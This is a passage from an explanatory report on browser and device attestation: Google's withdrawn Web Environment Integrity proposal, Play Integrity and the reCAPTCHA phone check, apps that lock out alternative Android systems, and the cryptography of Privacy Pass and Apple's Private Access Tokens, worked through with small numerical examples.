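Several people inside the Chromium project were nearly as critical. Dana Jansens argued that a server should never need to trust the client, because the web works on the assumption that the browser serves its user. Yoav Weiss singled out the browser's name as the riskiest field. Other browsers built on Chromium often have to present themselves as Chrome so that badly written sites will work, and a signed name would have stopped them from doing so. Alex Russell, of Microsoft, asked whether the proposal's success would entrench the two companies that dominate mobile computing. Justin Schuh, who joined the discussion as an independent observer, thought the design confused whether a user is authentic with whether a device is unaltered. By late July, Byers had written that he would not approve the proposal in its current state, even for a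 trial.

The W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features, did not write a feedback document on WEI, though people often cited one. A website called Trendy Digests reported that the document existed, and Wikipedia's article repeated the claim. Moon (2023), replying to a question on the group's mailing list, called the claim false and said that the group had done nothing official about the proposal. Berjon (2023) suggested that the confusion probably arose because a privacy task force had used WEI as a test case for its draft principles, without reviewing WEI itself. W3C (2023) stated that the proposal had no standing there. The engineers had discussed it with a W3C community group on fraud in April, but that did not make it part of the organisation's standards work.

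### The precedent of Encrypted Media Extensions

Browser makers had faced a similar choice before. In the web's early years, most video played through Adobe Flash, a plug-in with built-in copy protection. In the early 2010s, browsers began to phase out Flash and play video themselves. The large streaming services, Netflix in particular, refused to rely on the browsers' own playback without copy protection, because a browser under the user's control could save the film to disk.

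They proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) as an alternative. The streaming service sends an encrypted film, and a closed component in the browser, built to resist tampering by the computer's owner, decrypts and displays it. Anyone can still write a browser from the published standards, but it can't play the service's films without a component that the service accepts.

EME was highly controversial, but every major browser eventually included it. Rescorla was at Mozilla when it decided to do so. Mozilla reasoned that the other browsers would adopt EME regardless, and that people who wanted to watch films would leave Firefox if it refused. It limited the damage by giving the EME component little access to the rest of the computer and preventing its use for tracking.

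This history supports Vivaldi's doubt about refusing to implement WEI. Once the largest browsers and some popular sites agree on a closed component, a smaller browser that rejects it loses users. Mozilla could confine the component, though, because EME controls only video playback, and the page around the video stays open to translation, ad blocking and screen readers. Sites could have required WEI for any request, including the one that loads the page. A browser maker could not have confined it in the same way, because the site and the attester would have set the conditions.

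### The holdback

The Web Environment Integrity proposal warned that some websites might shut out whole operating systems, and might also shut out browsers if the token named the browser. Attesters would have had to serve every browser that met certain baseline requirements on equal terms, but that rule would not have applied to websites.

Wiser and colleagues therefore considered a holdback, which would withhold attestation from a share of the devices that could pass. A website could not tell a held-back device from one that lacks the feature, so a site that refused everyone without a token would lose some of the customers it wanted to keep. The choice to hold back would apply to one device at one site and last for a significant time. If the system chose afresh for every request, a page could repeat the request until it got a token.

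If a site banned visitors without an attestation, the share of real visitors it would lose depends on *c*, the share of real visitors whose devices can attest, and *h*, the share of those devices for which the system withholds attestation.

share of real visitors lost = (1 − c) + c × h

A hypothetical site has 1,000 real visitors, of whom 900 can attest. If it blocks everyone without a token, it loses the other 100. A 5% holdback leaves 45 of the 900 without tokens as well, raising the loss to 145 people, or 14.5%. If 99% of visitors can attest, only 10 cannot, and the holdback blocks another 49.5 on average.

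| Real visitors who can attest | Loss without a holdback | Loss with a 5% holdback |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% |

The holdback makes the most difference in the second row, where coverage is 99%. Without it, a site that banned visitors who lacked attestation would lose only 1% of its visitors. With it, the site would lose 5.95%, nearly six times as many, but still less than half the 14.5% it would lose at 90% coverage. To keep the loss at 14.5% as coverage rose to 99%, the holdback would have to grow from 5% to about 13.6%. Byers had instead suggested starting with a relatively large holdback and shrinking it as long as the feature did good and no harm appeared. Coverage would probably have risen over the same years, so both changes would have reduced the share of visitors a site lost by imposing a ban.

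EFF thought many sites would accept such losses, or would tell the affected visitors to clear their browser data and try again. If clearing the data triggered a new draw, one retry would let in 95% of the held-back visitors. In the 90% example, the site's loss would fall from 14.5% to about 10.2%, close to the 10% it would lose with no holdback.

The holdback would also not have prevented milder discrimination. Suppose sites admit visitors with tokens at once and give everyone else a CAPTCHA. A person with a supported phone would see a CAPTCHA at about one site in twenty, while a person on an unsupported system would see one at every site. The proposal intended this kind of use when it described tokens reducing friction for some visitors, and no site would lose much by adopting it.

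A larger holdback would have protected excluded users better, but it would have weakened the check. If the ticket seller has to admit visitors without tokens, the scalper's five hundred programs can get in without them too. Wiser acknowledged that bad actors could hide among the held-back devices, and reported that anti-fraud companies expected WEI to be less useful with a holdback. It would still have had some value for statistics. A site operator who sees 855 attested visits can expect about 45 more from similar devices in the holdback, so 5,000 visits without tokens would need another explanation, though the operator couldn't tell which of them to refuse.

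Critics objected to the holdback from both sides of this trade-off. Palmer wrote that it would remove what little security WEI offered without stopping sites from locking out particular browsers. Mozilla thought it was unlikely to work. EFF pointed to a conflict of interest, since Google would choose the holdback percentage. A small percentage would leave more ad clicks authenticated, which Google could sell at a higher price, while a large one would mainly help competing browsers.

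Byers replied that every argument against the holdback applied equally to people whose browsers were too old, too new or opposed to the scheme on principle. If a missing token was intolerable for users in the holdback, he asked, what would happen to these people, and to anyone who built a browser from source? Wiser agreed that this problem might finally force Google to adopt a holdback, but said a better technical solution might still be found.

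Google had given up on the idea by September. Pfeiffenberger told the W3C session that the feedback showed the holdback did not go far enough, and that neither the browser nor the user had an incentive to maintain it. The safeguard would have lasted only as long as Google was willing to keep it, because a browser that withheld tokens would expose its users to blocks and puzzles that a rival's users avoided. Users in the holdback would also want to turn it off, and Pfeiffenberger noted that they could.

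### The withdrawal and what Google built instead

At the same session, Pfeiffenberger said that Google was no longer exploring WEI for the web and should not ship anything that required specific browsers or configurations. He proposed the narrower aim of establishing that a request came from a single user who was within a site's limit, even if that user had unlocked the device or modified its software.

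John Wilander of Apple asked why this needed an outside party when a server could just tell the browser to allow ten requests a day. Pfeiffenberger answered that the user can modify the browser. A scalper would change it to ignore the limit, so the limit has to depend on something scarce that the scalper cannot rewrite. The W3C minutes show no agreement on what that should be. Ben Savage of Meta suggested government IDs, but Pfeiffenberger was wary of centralised control, and Ben VanderSloot of Mozilla feared that such IDs would come to be used for other purposes.

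On 2 November 2023, Wiser announced that, after considering the feedback, Google would no longer pursue the proposal, had archived its documents and would remove the code from Chromium. The same day, Android Developers Blog's *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023) announced a smaller project, the WebView Media Integrity API.

A WebView displays web pages inside an Android app, for example a video player in a news app. The app's developer controls the WebView and can read or change what passes through it. This is useful when the app shows its own pages, but it also lets a dishonest developer alter someone else's video or fake a viewer's clicks. With the new interface, the company that supplies the video can request a verdict on the device and the app. The verdict contains no user or device ID, and the interface works whichever app store the app came from, but it requires Google's services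 on the phone, so versions of Android without them cannot supply a verdict. The Android Developers Blog said there were no plans to extend the interface beyond embedded media or to browsers.

The main fear about WEI, that websites would lock out rival browsers, applies less here because an app's developer picks the component that displays the page, and apps could already request attestations directly. People whose phones lack Google's services are no better off, since a media company could refuse to play video on those phones. Dominic Farolino, a Chromium engineer, had worried during the summer that Google might exempt WebViews from the holdback, and the November announcement did not mention a holdback.

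Google later built the interface. Chromium's *Test that Aw Media Integrity API status uses source origin*, a change to the project's code, adds tests for it. Android Developers' *WebViewMediaIntegrityApiStatusConfig* documents its settings, which appeared in version 1.10.0 of the programming library for WebViews. By default, the interface is on and may share the app's name. An app can switch the interface off, for all sites or particular ones, or keep it on but withhold the name. The 2023 proposal had mentioned an opt-in by apps as one possible condition for revealing such information, but the finished version instead lets them opt out.

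## Device checks now in use: Play Integrity and reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification

Google gave up Web Environment Integrity for browsers, but Android apps could already get a similar verdict from Play Integrity. Google announced Play Integrity in 2022 to replace an older check, SafetyNet Attestation, which it shut down completely in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). In 2026 Google also added a phone check to reCAPTCHA, so the software on a person's phone can now affect which websites they can reach from their computer.

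### What Play Integrity reports

When a customer opens a banking app, the app can ask Google to check the phone. Google's servers produce a signed token, and the app forwards it to the bank's server, which decides what to allow. By default the token covers the app that made the request, whether Google Play installed that app, and whether the phone is a genuine, certified Android device.

Google grades the phone at three levels. The definitions below come from Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* and took effect in May 2025 for phones with Android 13 or later.

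| Verdict | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Basic | A physical Android device whose hardware can attest; the owner may have unlocked it or installed an uncertified system |
| Device | A certified device with a locked bootloader, running a certified manufacturer's system |
| Strong | Everything in the device verdict, plus security updates within the past year for every part of the system |

The bootloader is the program that starts the operating system, and a locked one starts only a system whose signature it can verify. By default, apps receive only the device verdict. Developers can opt in to the other two, which are available only for copies of the app that Google Play installed or updated.

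Google sets the requirements for certification. A certified device has passed hundreds of Google's compatibility tests and shipped with Play Protect, Google's anti-malware software. A system without Google's software therefore cannot get the device verdict, however secure it is. Google also puts the attestation key in the phone's hardware. The service works only on phones that have the Play Store and Play services, the background software that connects apps to Google.

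Google points out that Play Integrity doesn't block anyone itself, since each developer chooses how to respond. A developer might ask for extra proof when an unfamiliar phone opens an account, or put less trusted phones together on one game server. A ticket seller with an app could sell directly to phones with the device verdict and ask everyone else to confirm by email. But a developer can also refuse every phone that fails, which is simpler.

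Google's main evidence that the check works is its report that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps (Android Developers Blog, 2024). Those apps may also have better defences of other kinds, so the check may account for only part of the difference. The figure doesn't show how many legitimate customers the apps turned away.

### From a flagged visit to a scanned code

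On 22 April 2026 Google launched Google Cloud Fraud Defense, a platform that includes reCAPTCHA and is meant to assess people, bots and AI agents together. In *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, Zhen (2026) justified the platform by pointing to agents that now carry out whole transactions, bringing new kinds of fraud as well as new customers. The launch included an "AI-resistant" challenge that requires a human when an agent's behaviour looks fraudulent. Google's help page calls this mobile verification.

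Suppose the ticket seller uses Fraud Defense, and the fan's agent opens the sale in a browser on her laptop. Google's script scores the visit, and likely bots get low scores. The seller's rules determine when a challenge appears. A rule can use the score, the visitor's network address, the name the browser reports, or the identity of an agent that Google has verified (Google Cloud, *Configure challenge policies*). One of Google's example rules challenges any sign-up that scores below 0.7. If no rule matches, the visitor sees no challenge.

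If the visit triggers the new challenge, the laptop displays a QR code. The fan scans it with her phone and, on Android, presses a button to confirm. The phone runs the verification in its trusted execution environment, a protected area separate from the rest of the system. If she is browsing on the phone, she sees a button instead of the code. Google Cloud requires Play services version 25.41.30 or later on Android. For iPhones it lists iOS 16 or later, with either the reCAPTCHA app or an App Clip, a small program that runs without a separate installation. The minimum on Google's help page is lower, at iOS 15, though users of versions before 16.4 have to install the app.

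Google's instructions don't list what the phone sends back, and they mention neither a Play Integrity verdict nor the certification one would require. Friendly Captcha's *Google Cloud Fraud Defense*, a page from a competing CAPTCHA company, makes the fair complaint that Google's public documents don't fully explain which device signals Google collects or how long it keeps them. The scan links a visit on one machine to a particular phone, at least for long enough to approve the visit. InfoQ (2026) describes a change that makes websites using reCAPTCHA legally responsible for deciding how visitors' personal data is used, with Google processing it for them. The ticket seller therefore now has to answer for data that Google's documents only partly describe.

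The QR-code challenge is not yet available to every site. It entered Preview, a stage before general release, on 24 July, according to Google Cloud's release notes, *reCAPTCHA* (2026). Sites have to ask Google to add them to an allow-list before they can use QR codes. Google says it protects over 14 million domains, and it automatically made all existing reCAPTCHA customers Fraud Defense customers, but that does not mean all those domains show the code. Challenges start with pictures by default, and there is no rule in Google's guide for when an approved site will show a QR code instead.

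### The fallback and its cost

Google now describes the phone check as experimental and lets people who can't complete it click a button to get a picture or audio puzzle instead. An earlier version of Google's help page listed the same phone requirements but didn't mention these alternatives, so Android Authority reported in May that suspicious visits would require a scan instead of an image puzzle.

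The fallback means nobody needs an approved phone to pass the challenge. But a bot can click the fallback button too, and Google Cloud warns that sophisticated automation or click farms, where people solve puzzles for pay, can sometimes beat picture and audio challenges. The holdback in the 2023 proposal had the same difficulty. If scanning proves effective, sites will have a reason to ask Google to remove the fallback.

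A successful scan is also weaker evidence than Zhen suggests by calling it proof of human presence. It makes it likely that someone, or something, has a suitable phone to hand, but a scalper could hire people to scan codes, or build a rack of phones that scan and press the button automatically. The phones would still cost money, so the check could make bulk fraud less profitable, which is the other aim Zhen gives. The effect depends on how many approvals one phone can supply in a day, and Google's instructions give no limit.

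The scan interrupts the fan's errand but does not prevent it, because her agent can wait while she takes out her phone. An agent that shops overnight, or one whose user has no suitable phone, has to attempt the puzzle or give up. Sites can exempt agents that Google recognises, and one of Google's sample rules skips the challenge for an agent called "google-agent". A seller cannot write such a rule for the hobbyist's program, which has no verified name, but could still exempt it by network address.

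Google is testing another challenge that needs no approved phone. The visitor waves or makes another gesture at a webcam, and Google analyses the hand's movement (McNeal, 2026, *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA*). People who cannot do this get the picture and audio puzzles. The check would work with any operating system, but it relies on video of the visitor.

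### EFF's critique and the effect on desktop computers

In July 2026 EFF attacked the phone check as a revival of the 2023 plan. In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, Doctorow (2026) argued that it would let companies shut out people who run versions of Android without Google's software. Many of them chose those versions to block ads and tracking, and he thought it wrong to redesign their devices to reveal to strangers what they would rather keep private. EFF added that authoritarian governments want Google's data, citing American officials' use of it to identify protesters and find migrants.

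EFF's comparison with Web Environment Integrity is right about who holds the power. The website sets the rule, Google supplies the answer, and the phone's owner cannot change it. But the comparison goes too far in treating the two as equally bad. Under Google's instructions, the website gets no information about the laptop's browser, so the user can keep her ad blocker and use a browser she compiled herself. The new check applies to visits that a site's rules flag, and visitors who fail it currently get a puzzle. Web Environment Integrity, proposed in 2023, would have let a site demand a token with every request, but it never got beyond a prototype, while sites are already using the new check.

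Early press reports, including Android Authority's May article and heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA*, focused on the hurdle for "de-Googled" phones, which run Google-free versions of Android. GrapheneOS, which develops one of those versions, pointed out in a thread on X that the change could affect a much larger group, because anyone on a Windows or Linux computer could end up needing an iPhone or certified Android phone to use a website. It warned that control of reCAPTCHA lets Google impose this on "an enormous amount of the web", as quoted in Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026).

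This is a warning about what Google could do, since the puzzles remain available and sites need Google's permission to show the code. It still matters for open computing because a person could have full control of her computer and browser, and a site could still make her access depend on a phone that she does not control in the same way. A site could also require a phone from people who don't have a smartphone.

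It is also less certain than the headlines implied that alternative Android systems are excluded. Google's written requirement is a version of Play services, so a phone with no Google software fails. GrapheneOS users can install Play services, but Google has not published what the phone check examines, so it is unclear whether their phones would then pass.

### Apps that refuse alternative systems

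The evidence about apps is firmer, although it varies by case. Volkswagen has confirmed that it blocks alternative operating systems. It changed its servers so that its app works only on phones that come with Google's Play services. Owners with GrapheneOS, LineageOS or /e/OS can no longer use their phones to check their car's remaining range, book a service appointment, or control charging and air conditioning. Volkswagen told the German news site heise that it was looking into the matter but that users should not expect access back soon (Holwerda, 2026, *Volkswagen blocks custom Android ROM users from VW application*). A support email quoted by Consumer Rights Wiki attributes the block to the app's dependence on "security-relevant system components and certified Android standards".

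GrapheneOS users also lose tap-to-pay with Google Wallet, Google's own payment app. The GrapheneOS project has found substitutes in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America, but North America, home to about 35% of its users, has the fewest options (Keverenge, 2026, *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*). Google cannot attribute this restriction to another developer, because it both develops Wallet and provides the attestation.

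Governments also use the check. According to Consumer Rights Wiki, the European Union's Digital Identity Wallet requires Android phones to pass Play Integrity. In February 2025, users asked the developers on the project's official code site to drop the requirement, saying it kept people with LineageOS, GrapheneOS, unlocked bootloaders or older phones from accessing their digital government documents. The EU's age-verification app drew similar criticism that July for requiring an iPhone or a Google-approved Android device. The requirement matters more for government services than for a shopping app because citizens cannot switch to another government's service.

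anoni.net's *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) collects customer reports that, since a mid-October update, the bank's app has intermittently blocked payments through Wero, a European payment service, on systems such as GrapheneOS. Customers can still open the app and see their accounts. Some people with the same version of the app could still pay. A user of SNS Bank, which belongs to the same group, reported the same problem. As of 8 November, anoni.net had found no public announcement from ASN.

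Customers also posted letters from the bank and from Wero's operator, the European Payments Initiative. The article's Chinese version, *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026), summarises these letters. ASN argues that alternative operating systems bypass or replace the protections built into ordinary phones, so it cannot guarantee that payments are safe. It is studying whether to support these systems but promises nothing. Other customers reported that Wero payments work on GrapheneOS in the apps of two other banks, Triodos and N26. If they are right, banks can offer Wero without excluding GrapheneOS.

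The British payment company Revolut is a more disputed case. In August 2026, GrapheneOS said some of its users were again having trouble logging in and accused Revolut of deliberately shutting them out. According to GrapheneOS, Revolut cited security concerns. The project replied that Revolut's app still supports Android 9, which came out in 2018 (Horne, 2026, *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*).

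### Whether a pass means a secure phone

The Revolut dispute raises the question of what a verdict measures. Applied to three hypothetical phones, Google's published rules give these results.

| Phone | Basic | Device | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Pixel, fully updated GrapheneOS, locked bootloader | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Certified Android 13 phone, no update for two years | Passes | Passes | Fails |
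| Certified Android 12 phone, no update for three years | Passes | Passes | Can pass |

An app that accepts the device verdict therefore admits a phone with two years of publicly known security holes and refuses one with every available fix. The strong verdict considers updates only on Android 13 and later, so an older phone can get a better result than a newer one that is equally out of date. The token can include the Android version, so developers can correct for this, but only by writing an extra rule.

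Google estimated that requiring an update within the past year would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5% on phones with Android 13 or later. That suggests many phones had been passing the strictest test without recent updates. These phones can still pass the default device test.

The GrapheneOS project describes its own system as far more secure than anything Play Integrity permits. Play Integrity's verdicts show whether Google recognises a system, so they neither support nor contradict this claim. Recognition is useful to a bank because an unrecognised system could be GrapheneOS, but it could also be one that a thief has altered to steal passwords. To find out how secure a phone is, a bank needs a way to recognise more systems and to check when each was last updated.

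### The hardware check that can recognise other systems

Android already has a way to do this, called hardware key attestation. An app asks the phone's protected hardware to create a new key, and the hardware issues a signed certificate for it. The certificate describes the phone and includes a challenge from the app's server, so that nobody can reuse an old certificate. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* sets out the fields, which include the app's identity, the date of the latest security patch, whether the bootloader is locked, and a fingerprint of the key that signed the operating system.

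The certificate labels a system as "Verified" or "SelfSigned", among other states. To accept GrapheneOS, a bank's server checks the certificate's signatures, allows the SelfSigned state, and compares the signing-key fingerprint with a list that GrapheneOS publishes. The list covers 21 models, all of them Google Pixels that still receive proper security updates. The fingerprint identifies the signing key, not the software version, so it stays the same after an update. The bank adds an entry for each new phone model, whereas the laptop owner in the earlier example had to ask for approval after every change.

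In a letter that a customer posted, the European Payments Initiative said it used Play Integrity instead of hardware attestation because the latter can show that a key is in protected hardware but cannot verify the app or the operating system. Android's documentation contradicts much of this, since the attestation certificate identifies both the app and the key used to verify the operating system at startup. The objection is stronger if it concerns attacks after the phone has started, but any check of this kind would have difficulty detecting those. Play Integrity does have a practical advantage, because Google handles the complicated work of interpreting the certificate and can lower a phone's verdict when it detects excessive activity or a stolen key.

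Hardware attestation also has weaknesses. Anyone who extracts a key from one phone can fake certificates until Google revokes that key, and some cheap phones came with faulty versions of the feature. GrapheneOS recommends pinning, in which a service records a phone's key on the first visit and checks for the same key on later visits. Pinning suits a bank, which already knows its customers, but it would let a website track visitors who expect to be anonymous.

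The method also leaves Google with some control. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* explains that trust in the certificate depends on the key at the top of the chain of signatures. For certified phones, that key belongs to Google. A bank can therefore choose which operating systems to accept, but it still relies on Google to vouch for the hardware. A hobbyist who compiles her own version of GrapheneOS signs it with her own key, which isn't on any service's list of accepted keys.

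GrapheneOS depends on phones whose owners can unlock the bootloader to install another system. *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives* (Rudra, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the project accused Google of pressuring phone makers and said it expects Google to start locking Pixel bootloaders. If Google did this on new Pixels, buyers couldn't install GrapheneOS on them, so banks' willingness to accept it would make little difference to those buyers.

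### Why Mozilla added the check to Firefox

News emerged in June 2026 that Mozilla, which had opposed Web Environment Integrity, was adding Play Integrity to Firefox for Android. The new code requests a token and passes it to the server through which Mozilla offers AI features such as Smart Window. *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks* (Sneddon, 2026) explains that Mozilla wanted to limit how much each user could use these features. Firefox still installs and runs on uncertified phones, but their users may lose some of the AI tools.

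Mozilla had the same problem as the ticket seller. Firefox's code is public, so anyone could write a program that imitates the browser and sends AI requests in bulk, using computing capacity that Mozilla has to provide. Google offered a ready-made way to confirm that a request came from an unmodified copy of Firefox, installed by Google Play on a certified phone.

That condition excludes more people than a rate limit needs to. Someone who compiles Firefox herself, or installs it from another source, fails the check even if her phone is certified and she makes only one request a day. Mozilla argues that sites facing bulk abuse need only a rate limit, but here it asked for proof of approved software to impose one.

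The inconsistency is smaller than some critics suggested, because Mozilla is protecting its own optional service rather than deciding which browsers may visit other people's sites. But the case shows how a company can object to attestation in principle and still use it when strangers can run up its costs. Sneddon notes that Mozilla could have used less restrictive attestation interfaces and had said it was open to exploring them.

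## Privacy Pass and Apple's Private Access Tokens

Privacy Pass is a protocol that lets a visitor prove to a website that they passed a check, without revealing who they are. The visitor passes the check once, collects some tokens, and uses one whenever a site asks. The mathematics prevents even the company that signed the tokens from matching a used token to the person who collected it. In 2022 Apple built a version into iPhones and Macs under the name Private Access Tokens, which checks the device instead of having the visitor solve a puzzle, as the original did.

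### Sparing Tor users repeated CAPTCHAs

The Tor network hides people's internet addresses by relaying their traffic, so many users reach the web through a few shared addresses. Cloudflare scored each address on its past behaviour, so one abuser could ruin the score for everyone who shared it. *Privacy Pass* (Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that Cloudflare challenged 17% of requests from Tor, compared with 1.04% of all requests.

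Cookies could not spare users repeated CAPTCHAs without a loss of privacy. If a cookie worked at only one site, the user would face a new CAPTCHA at every other site, but if it worked at all of Cloudflare's customers, Cloudflare could link the user's visits. Numbered tokens have the same privacy flaw. Cloudflare's *Enabling anonymous access to the web with privacy-preserving cryptography* compares them to numbered drink tickets at a music festival, where the staff at the gate could tell the bar who was holding which ticket.

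The team released Privacy Pass as a browser extension in November 2017. A user who solved one CAPTCHA received 30 tokens, and the extension used one each time another site behind Cloudflare presented a challenge. It also fixed pages whose style files were behind a separate CAPTCHA that the user never saw and so could not solve. Within three weeks the extension had 8,499 users on Chrome and 3,489 on Firefox.

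### The four roles in the 2024 standards

The IETF published Privacy Pass in June 2024 as three documents, RFC 9576 to 9578. The first, *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024), divides the work among a client, an attester that checks the client, an issuer that signs the tokens, and a site.

Suppose the ticket seller uses Privacy Pass. The exchange with the fan's browser then runs as follows.

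1. The browser requests the sale page, and the seller replies with a challenge that names an issuer it trusts.
2. The browser goes to an attester that this issuer accepts and passes its check, which might involve a CAPTCHA, a genuine device or a valid account.
3. The browser sends the issuer a disguised token request, usually through the attester, and the issuer signs it.
4. The browser removes the disguise and repeats its original request with the token attached. The seller checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has spent this token before.

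If the browser already has a suitable token, it can go straight to the last step.

The seller has to trust the issuer, and the issuer has to trust its attesters. The fan has to trust the attester not to pass on what it learns about her, but the design assumes that the issuer and the site may be malicious. One company can play several roles, as Cloudflare did in 2017 when it was attester, issuer and site operator. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood consider this arrangement acceptable when the attester's check is a puzzle, but not when it identifies the visitor, as an account login does.

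### How blinding works

The disguise in the third step is called blinding. The client picks a random number *t* and hashes it to get H(*t*). It also picks a random blinding factor *r*, which it keeps secret. The issuer has a private key *k*.

- The client sends H(t)^r.
- The issuer returns H(t)^(rk).
- The client removes r and is left with H(t)^k.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 4 produce eleven different remainders before they repeat, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. The client undoes the exponent 5 by raising the result to the power 9, because 5 × 9 = 45, which leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 11.

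| Step | Calculation | Result modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Client hashes *t* | H(t) | 4 |
| Client blinds with r = 5 | 4^5 = 1,024 | 12 |
| Issuer signs with k = 3 | 12^3 = 1,728 | 3 |
| Client unblinds with 9 | 3^9 = 19,683 | 18 |

The result matches 4^3 = 64, which also leaves a remainder of 18. The client now has the issuer's signature on 4, although the issuer has seen only 12 and 3.

To spend the token, the client reveals *t* and proves that it knows 18. The issuer hashes *t* to get 4, raises 4 to the power of its private key, and confirms that the result is 18. It also records *t* so that nobody can spend the token twice. In the 2018 version, the client derives a key from 18 instead of sending the number, and uses that key to compute a short code over its request. This prevents an eavesdropper from attaching the token to a different request.

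The issuer might try to work out which earlier request produced a token. Suppose clients spend three tokens on the same day, and the issuer compares each with the 12 requests in its records.

| Hash of the spent token | Signed value | Blinding factor that would have produced 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 5 |
| 9 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |

For each of the three tokens, exactly one blinding factor produces 12. The client chose its factor at random from ten equally likely ones, so 12 is equally likely whichever token the client blinded. Davidson and colleagues prove in the 2018 paper that the issuer's records favour no token over another, however much computing power the issuer has.

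Protection against forgery does depend on such a limit. In the example, anyone could find *k* by trying exponents until one turned 12 into 3. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with numbers of realistic size.

The hash prevents another kind of forgery. A client with the signed values 18 and 16 could multiply them to get 12, a valid signature on 13, the product of 4 and 9. But to spend it, the client would need to find a *t* that hashes to 13, and it could not do that with a real hash function.

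### Stopping an issuer from marking its users

A dishonest issuer could get around blinding by using a different key for each user. When a token came back, the issuer would try every key and identify the user by the one that worked. Davidson's *Privacy Pass*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, explains that the remedy is for the issuer to publish a commitment to one key and prove that it used this key for every token.

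In the example, the issuer publishes 2^3 = 8. It then has to show that the exponent that takes 2 to 8 also takes 12 to 3, without revealing the exponent. It picks a random number, say 7, and computes 2^7, which leaves 13, and 12^7, which leaves 16. It hashes these together with the public numbers to get a challenge *c*, say 4, and calculates

s = 7 − c × k = 7 − 4 × 3 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11.

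The client receives only 4 and 6. It computes 2^6 × 8^4, which leaves a remainder of 13, and 12^6 × 3^4, which leaves 16. It hashes these results with the same public numbers and checks that the answer is again 4. With numbers of realistic size, the check would have a negligible chance of passing if the issuer had used another key for this client. One proof can cover a whole batch of tokens.

The proof is useful only if every client sees the same commitment, so the issuer has to publish the commitment somewhere that lets all clients compare what they see. When Davidson wrote the post, the extension's code for checking the proof was still unfinished.

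### Tokens that any site can check

Checking the token in the example requires the private key, so only the issuer can do it. That suited Cloudflare in 2017, when it both signed and accepted the tokens. An independent ticket seller would have to send each token to the issuer to be checked, or obtain the key, which would also let it make tokens.

The second type in the standard avoids this by using RSA signatures, which are made with a private key and checked with a public one. *RSA Blind Signatures*, by Denis, Jacobs and Wood, traces the blind version to David Chaum's work on untraceable payments. With a public exponent *e* and a private exponent *d*, the client multiplies its message *m* by r^e. The issuer raises the product to the power *d*, which gives m^d × r, and the client divides by *r* to get the signature m^d.

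For example, suppose the modulus is 33, e = 3, d = 7, the message is 5 and the blinding factor is 2. The client computes 5 × 2^3 = 40 and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The issuer computes 7^7 and returns its remainder, 28, which the client divides by the blinding factor to get 14. Any site can then check the token by computing 14^3 = 2,744, whose remainder is the original message, 5.

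According to *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols*, by Celi, Davidson and colleagues, a site can therefore pick an issuer and accept its tokens without asking permission. The issuer doesn't learn which site wanted the token. The drawback is that RSA tokens are larger. Davidson estimates that they take about 2,048 bits, compared with about 256 for the first type of token.

### Apple's version

*Replace CAPTCHAs with Private Access Tokens* (Pauly, 2022) introduced Apple's tokens to developers as a way to recognise legitimate devices and people without compromising their identity. The tokens reached iPhones with iOS 16 that September, and users could turn them on or off with a setting. Apple uses RSA blinding, according to hCaptcha, a CAPTCHA company that accepts the tokens.

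Apple is the attester. According to Educated Guesswork, which draws on Apple's presentation, Apple checks that the hardware is genuine, that the user's iCloud account is in good standing and, optionally, that the device has not requested too many tokens. A separate company, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, issues the token. The site then checks the token with the issuer's public key.

| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
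|---|---|---|
| Apple, as attester | The device, its account and its network address; which issuer will sign | Which site the person is visiting, if the issuer serves many sites |
| The issuer | That Apple vouches for some device | Which device; in the basic version, also which site |
| The site | That some device passed; the visitor's network address and whatever else the request reveals | Which device or account passed |

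The condition in the first row is necessary because an issuer that signed tokens for only one site would reveal that site to Apple. The last row omits what a site can infer from a token's issuer. Cloudflare's challenge page asks for tokens from two issuers, one for Apple's tokens and one for Cloudflare's research project, so Cloudflare knows that a visitor with a token from the first has an Apple device.

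The check provides no direct evidence that a person is using the device. As with other device checks, an AI agent operating the fan's own iPhone could pass, and so could a scalper who bought five hundred phones and kept their accounts in good standing. Tatoris and Guerreiro nevertheless wrote in *Private Access Tokens*, Cloudflare's launch announcement, that visitors could now "prove they're human" without a CAPTCHA.

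Limiting the tokens each device can supply would raise his costs further. On Apple's developer forum page *Replace CAPTCHAs with Private Access Tokens*, someone who had built a prototype reported that iOS 16 seemed to answer only one token challenge a minute. Even if that limit was deliberate, five hundred phones could still supply five hundred tokens in the first minute of a sale.

### If the attester and the issuer collude

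Mozilla warns that Apple's system depends on the attester and the issuer not colluding, because together they could track users. How much they could learn depends on the version of the protocol. Under a draft extension for limiting tokens, the issuer must learn something about the site. Apple, as the attester, knows the device, so the two companies could combine their records to list which devices had visited which sites.

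In the basic version, Apple and the issuer have less information to combine, because neither learns the site's name from the token request. The risk is greater when the issuer also handles traffic for the site, as Cloudflare does for many of its customers. Suppose the fan's iPhone requests a token at 10:00:03 and someone spends a token at the ticket seller a second later. If 4,000 devices requested tokens from that issuer in between, she is one of 4,000 candidates. If only three did, the timing nearly identifies her, and blinding can't hide the timing. Her network address might identify her anyway, since Apple and the site can both see it unless she uses a service that hides it.

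Browsers can weaken the timing clue by collecting tokens in advance. The architecture allows this, but it assumes that separate companies do not collude and leaves enforcement to others. Users therefore have to rely on the companies' promises and any applicable audits or laws.
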